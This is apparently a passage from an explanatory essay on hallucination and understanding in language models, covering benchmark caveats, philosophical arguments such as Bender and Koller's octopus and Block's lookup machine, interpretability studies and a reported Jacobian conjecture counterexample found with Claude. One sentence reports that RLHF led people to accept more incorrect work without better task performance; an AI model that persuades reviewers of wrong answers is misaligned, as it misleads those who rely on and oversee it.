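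Reasoning effort is easier to isolate, because testers can change it without changing the model. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right at "xhigh" and 56% at "high", so the higher setting accounts for only about one of the 18 points between GPT-5 at "high" and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". Fable 5.1 got 68% right at "max" and 67% at "xhigh" on version 1.1. Going from no reasoning to some could make a bigger difference.

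A model's name can be misleading. Artificial Analysis lists one version of Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that an older model answered some of the questions. If so, the score measures the two models together.

The ranking of models can also change with the test. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Anthropic's small model, Haiku, had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 48% for its larger models Sonnet and Opus. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports the reverse order on HalluHard without web search, with rates of 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. AA-Omniscience encourages models to decline when unsure, and Haiku left most of the questions it couldn't answer unanswered. HalluHard questions call for detailed answers with sources, and a small model has less knowledge to draw on.

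Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing scores for the same model before and after post-training, both with and without the option to abstain.

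## Arguments about error rates and understanding

Some linguists and philosophers argue that understanding depends on what a system learned from, or on how it produces its answers, so a language model could have an error rate of zero on every test and still understand nothing. Others have tried to say what understanding in a language model would consist of, and to look for it.

### Learning from text alone

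Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between those marks and what people use them to convey, such as a wish to have a window opened. To understand a sentence is to work out from its form what the speaker wanted to convey. They argue as follows:

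1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text receives form and nothing else.
3. No amount of form contains enough information to recover the connection.
4. Therefore such a model cannot learn meaning.

Their main example is an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. Once it can predict one person's replies well, it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other person sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with praise that followed similar messages in the past. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't give a useful answer. In another example, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never sees a program run, and then has to give a program's output.

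The argument also applies to hallucination. Training that corrects a model's outputs replaces some strings of text with others, and an octopus that sent fewer false messages still wouldn't know what a coconut was. In 2021, Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for this view.

The best reply is that the second premise is no longer true of chatbots. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from more than form. They accept that photographs, reading tests with marked answers, and even the unit tests in Java code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, could supply some of what is missing. Post-training supplies a good deal of it. In RLHF, people who compare two answers have some idea of what the prompt's writer wanted. In Chen and colleagues' training for factuality, a search checks each claim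 against the web, though the web is also mostly text. These signals carry little information, often a single number per answer, but they depend on more than which word usually comes next. If this reply is right, training against hallucination gives a text model some of what Bender and Koller think it lacks.

The third premise is also open to doubt. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any images of the board. One move can flip several discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a given square. Yet probes could read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's internal states. When researchers altered the internal record of one disc, the model switched to moves that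 were legal only on the altered board. It also produced legal moves in games that began with an opening excluded from the training data, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas text about coconuts leaves out much of what people know about them. But the experiment shows that a model can use form alone to recover structure it has never observed.

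Bender and Koller expected a model trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they asked GPT-2 what to do about a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do far better, although they have also had post-training. If a model that had never seen paired translations translated as well as one that had, this would seem to contradict Bender and Koller's thesis. They suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If one can interpret every success this way, no error rate would be evidence for or against the thesis.

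### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *bullshit* for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the idea to chatbots:

1. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth.
2. If it has intentions, they follow from its design, which is to produce text that resembles human writing, true or not.
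3. Either way it is indifferent to truth, so its output is bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues call a model's true sentences bullshit as well as its false ones. They object to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model is wrong, whereas they think the same process produces every answer. On this view, a model that makes fewer errors is more accurate but is still bullshitting.

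They call this *soft* bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead. *Hard* bullshit also misleads the audience about what the speaker is doing. They suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit too, because its developers selected it to seem like someone with beliefs and intentions, and selection can give a system something like a goal.

But if selection can give a system a goal, selecting for something else can give it a different one. TruthRL penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, so by the same reasoning, a model trained with it has the function of stating truths and otherwise declining to answer.

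How well this reply works depends on the reward. A right-or-wrong reward encourages the model to guess even when it has no basis for an answer, much as Frankfurt's bullshitter does. TruthRL's reward discourages such guesses. Using human approval as the reward can be worse than either, since Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made people accept more incorrect work without making the models better at the tasks. The argument from indifference therefore describes only some post-training well.

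Ferrando and colleagues' work on unfamiliar names suggests that a model's internal state can differ, before it answers, depending on whether it will recall a fact or invent one, so the claim that one process produces every answer is also too simple.

None of this refutes the first premise, because if a model has no intentions, rewards cannot make it care about truth. But a thermometer has no intentions either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers built it to measure temperature. Hicks and colleagues accept that a rock doesn't care about anything and is still not a bullshitter. Their argument depends on what developers designed the system to do, and training can change that.

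### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that would pass any conversational test without thinking. Imagine that programmers list every conversation a person could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. The user's next sentence narrows the list, and so on. Block's argument is:

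1. The machine can respond sensibly to whatever the user types.
2. It only looks up its responses, so all the intelligence in them is the programmers' and the machine itself has none.
3. Therefore, the ability to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

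The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large. Block roughly estimates that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had already considered one gap in its behaviour, that it couldn't discuss recent news, and replied that someone who had heard no news for 25 years could still be intelligent.

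Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It is a small version of Block's machine that someone could build. If Block is right, a perfect score can't establish understanding by itself, even on a test that covers every possible question.

No computer could store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a real system that handles enough new questions must use a process that needs less storage than a lookup table. The argument therefore does not show that language models are lookup tables. Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence even if intelligence consists of something else. Researchers usually have to look inside the system to find out what process it uses.

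Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network, in an experiment that Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail. The network learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so a table of all the answers is practical. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

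By then the network had a rule that turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with the standard trigonometric formulas for adding them. On a single circle, answers next to the right one score almost as high, so the network did the calculation at five different frequencies, and only the right answer scored high on all of them.

The error rate on the training sums was about zero both before and after this change. Testing the network on new sums revealed the change, and the internal analysis showed which rule the network was using. Block says his machine lacks a "richness" of processing, which he tentatively connects with applying abstract principles. The network acquired a very modest amount of this richness. But it only did addition, and it found the rule only when training penalised large weights, so the result doesn't show how much of a chatbot's arithmetic works this way.

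### Whether fine-tuning only selects a style

The superficial alignment hypothesis implies only that fine-tuning adds little knowledge, so a model could still understand a great deal. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in *LIMA*, where they turned a base model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples. Other researchers have got similar results by changing less than 1% of the weights, or by writing a careful prompt and changing none. The argument is that such small changes can't add much knowledge, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

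Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give "small" an exact meaning. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(*T*, δ) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* on *T* ≥ δ }

C(*T*, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program may also use a model's weights, θ. The hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(*T*, δ) is large and C(*T*, δ | θ) is small. Nobody can calculate the shortest program in general, so the researchers measured the shortest ones they could find, whose lengths are upper limits.

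The tests covered mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, were enough to get strong results from the models on some of these tasks. Models that had only been pretrained could already reach the best performance, but they typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to do so. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude smaller reached the same level.

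This supports the hypothesis for tasks like these, but it provides little evidence about learning facts. None of the three tasks mainly tests factual recall, and a short program can hold many facts. At about 50 bytes each, the 300 facts in the 1,000-question example would fill only 15 kilobytes. So a change that counts as superficial by this measure could contain everything the model had to learn.

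Other tests go against the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance kept improving according to a power law, with each further gain requiring a fixed multiple of the data. Suitable post-training also made models much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that combine several facts. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that such critics take the hypothesis to predict that performance will level off after a little fine-tuning, and that their own version does not predict this.

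*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what alignment training teaches. Their output became safer and less toxic, but they still fell short of aligned models on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result suggests that avoiding a popular falsehood takes more than a change of style.

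Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained this way beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly increased how often the models produced solutions they could already find. A team at Nvidia then reported that models trained for longer solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both results concern problems that a model can reason out, not arbitrary facts.

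### Understanding as a grasp of connections

Philosophers who study understanding largely agree that it involves seeing how things are connected. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm writes about seeing how parts depend on one another. Alison Hills and others connect it with the ability to handle new situations and to say what would happen if something were different. One way to test this is to ask how the tides would change if the Moon were closer.

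On this account, some errors matter much more than others. Many philosophers hold that understanding must rest on connections that actually exist, so a person who thinks the wind causes the tides doesn't understand tides, however many tide tables they have memorised. But a person who gets the time of high tide wrong at one small port may still understand tides well. A benchmark of isolated facts counts each mistake as one error, and most of its questions test for the second kind.

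Beckmann and Queloz use this idea to distinguish three kinds of understanding that researchers could look for inside a model:

- *Conceptual understanding*: the model has one internal representation for the many ways of referring to the same thing.
- *State-of-the-world understanding*: it connects these representations into facts, and in some cases updates them as things change.
- *Principled understanding*: it has a compact mechanism that generates a whole class of facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them.

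Their example of conceptual understanding is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's researchers identified with the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. That answer is false, but the model produced it by using a real concept in the wrong place, so a false statement does not always mean that the concept is missing.

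Othello-GPT is their example of a model that tracks a changing world, and the 113-hour clock is their example of a principle. Most questions on a test like SimpleQA are about facts that can't be derived from a principle. Better scores on such a test are evidence that a model has stored or can recall more connections between things, but hardly evidence of principled understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz partly agree with the possible objection that these cases are small or artificial. They point out that Othello is a closed world of 64 squares with nothing hidden, and that the model seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb suffice by then. They expect large models to combine real principles with shallow shortcuts. This would help explain how a model can define a concept correctly and then fail to use it, as in Mancoridis and colleagues'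 tests, since different mechanisms may produce the definition and the application.

"Does the model understand?" is a poor question to ask about a whole model. In a 2023 review of the debate, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested that there may be distinct modes of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits, and that a science of intelligence should study which mode suits which problem. Human understanding relies heavily on concepts and on models of cause and effect. A system that finds statistical patterns in far more data than any person could read may do better than people on some problems and much worse on others.

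### Whether knowing one's limits is part of understanding

There is a good case for counting the ability to notice where a principle stops working as part of understanding it, since anyone who applies the principle to a new case needs that ability. A doctor who knows how a drug acts in adults but prescribes it to an infant with the same confidence has misunderstood something about the drug.

But it is possible to judge one's own reliability well without understanding a subject, or to understand it and still judge badly. The small model in OpenAI's Māori example can identify its limits perfectly without understanding any Māori. An oceanographer who is far too confident about next year's sea temperatures may still understand the tides. The doctor needs knowledge about the drug, which a general habit of caution doesn't provide.

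A model's own reliability is more accurately treated as a separate subject, which the model can understand well or badly. Understanding it, by the philosophers' standard, would mean grasping what makes an answer unreliable, such as an obscure topic or an event after the training data ends, and applying this to new cases. Abstention training has produced only part of this. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft tests, the caution carried over to a new subject better than the judgment of when to be cautious.

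### A mathematical discovery by a model that gets facts wrong

Making many errors doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If this is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two very close points to the same place. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then always reverse the whole map.

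The counterexample sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

- *z*(1 + *xy*)³ + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, *xy* is −3/2, the first line gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines give zero. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the example with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

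The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it, because for a typical map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients would have to cancel to leave a constant determinant, far more than the number one can choose freely. The model also can't have copied the answer from its training data, since the problem was open. In Block's machine, by contrast, a programmer had already written every line.

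Claude models still make many factual errors, as the AA-Omniscience results of the later Fable 5.1 show. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude, a few days after the discovery of a counterexample, what most mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and the problem was still open. This answer agreed with older training data, so it isn't a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' definition. But Claude denied a true premise without grounds, which is the mistake Thakur and colleagues looked for in their Minecraft questions.

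Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts explains much of the contrast, because a model can work out and check only the systematic ones. Errors also matter less when answers can be checked. If a system proposed a thousand false counterexamples and one true one, the true one would still disprove the conjecture. But nobody can identify the correct birthday in a list of guesses without a record of it.

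People disagree about how much credit the model deserves. Cook compares Claude to a piece of chalk in a mathematician's hand. That seems to give Claude too little credit, since chalk doesn't narrow down a search that is hopeless by brute force. But finding an example is different from understanding why it works, and the geometric explanation came afterwards.

Tao describes the map as a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Someone who understands this can predict that a third point also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0), and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) does. We can't tell from the formula alone whether Fable 5 used any such idea to find it.
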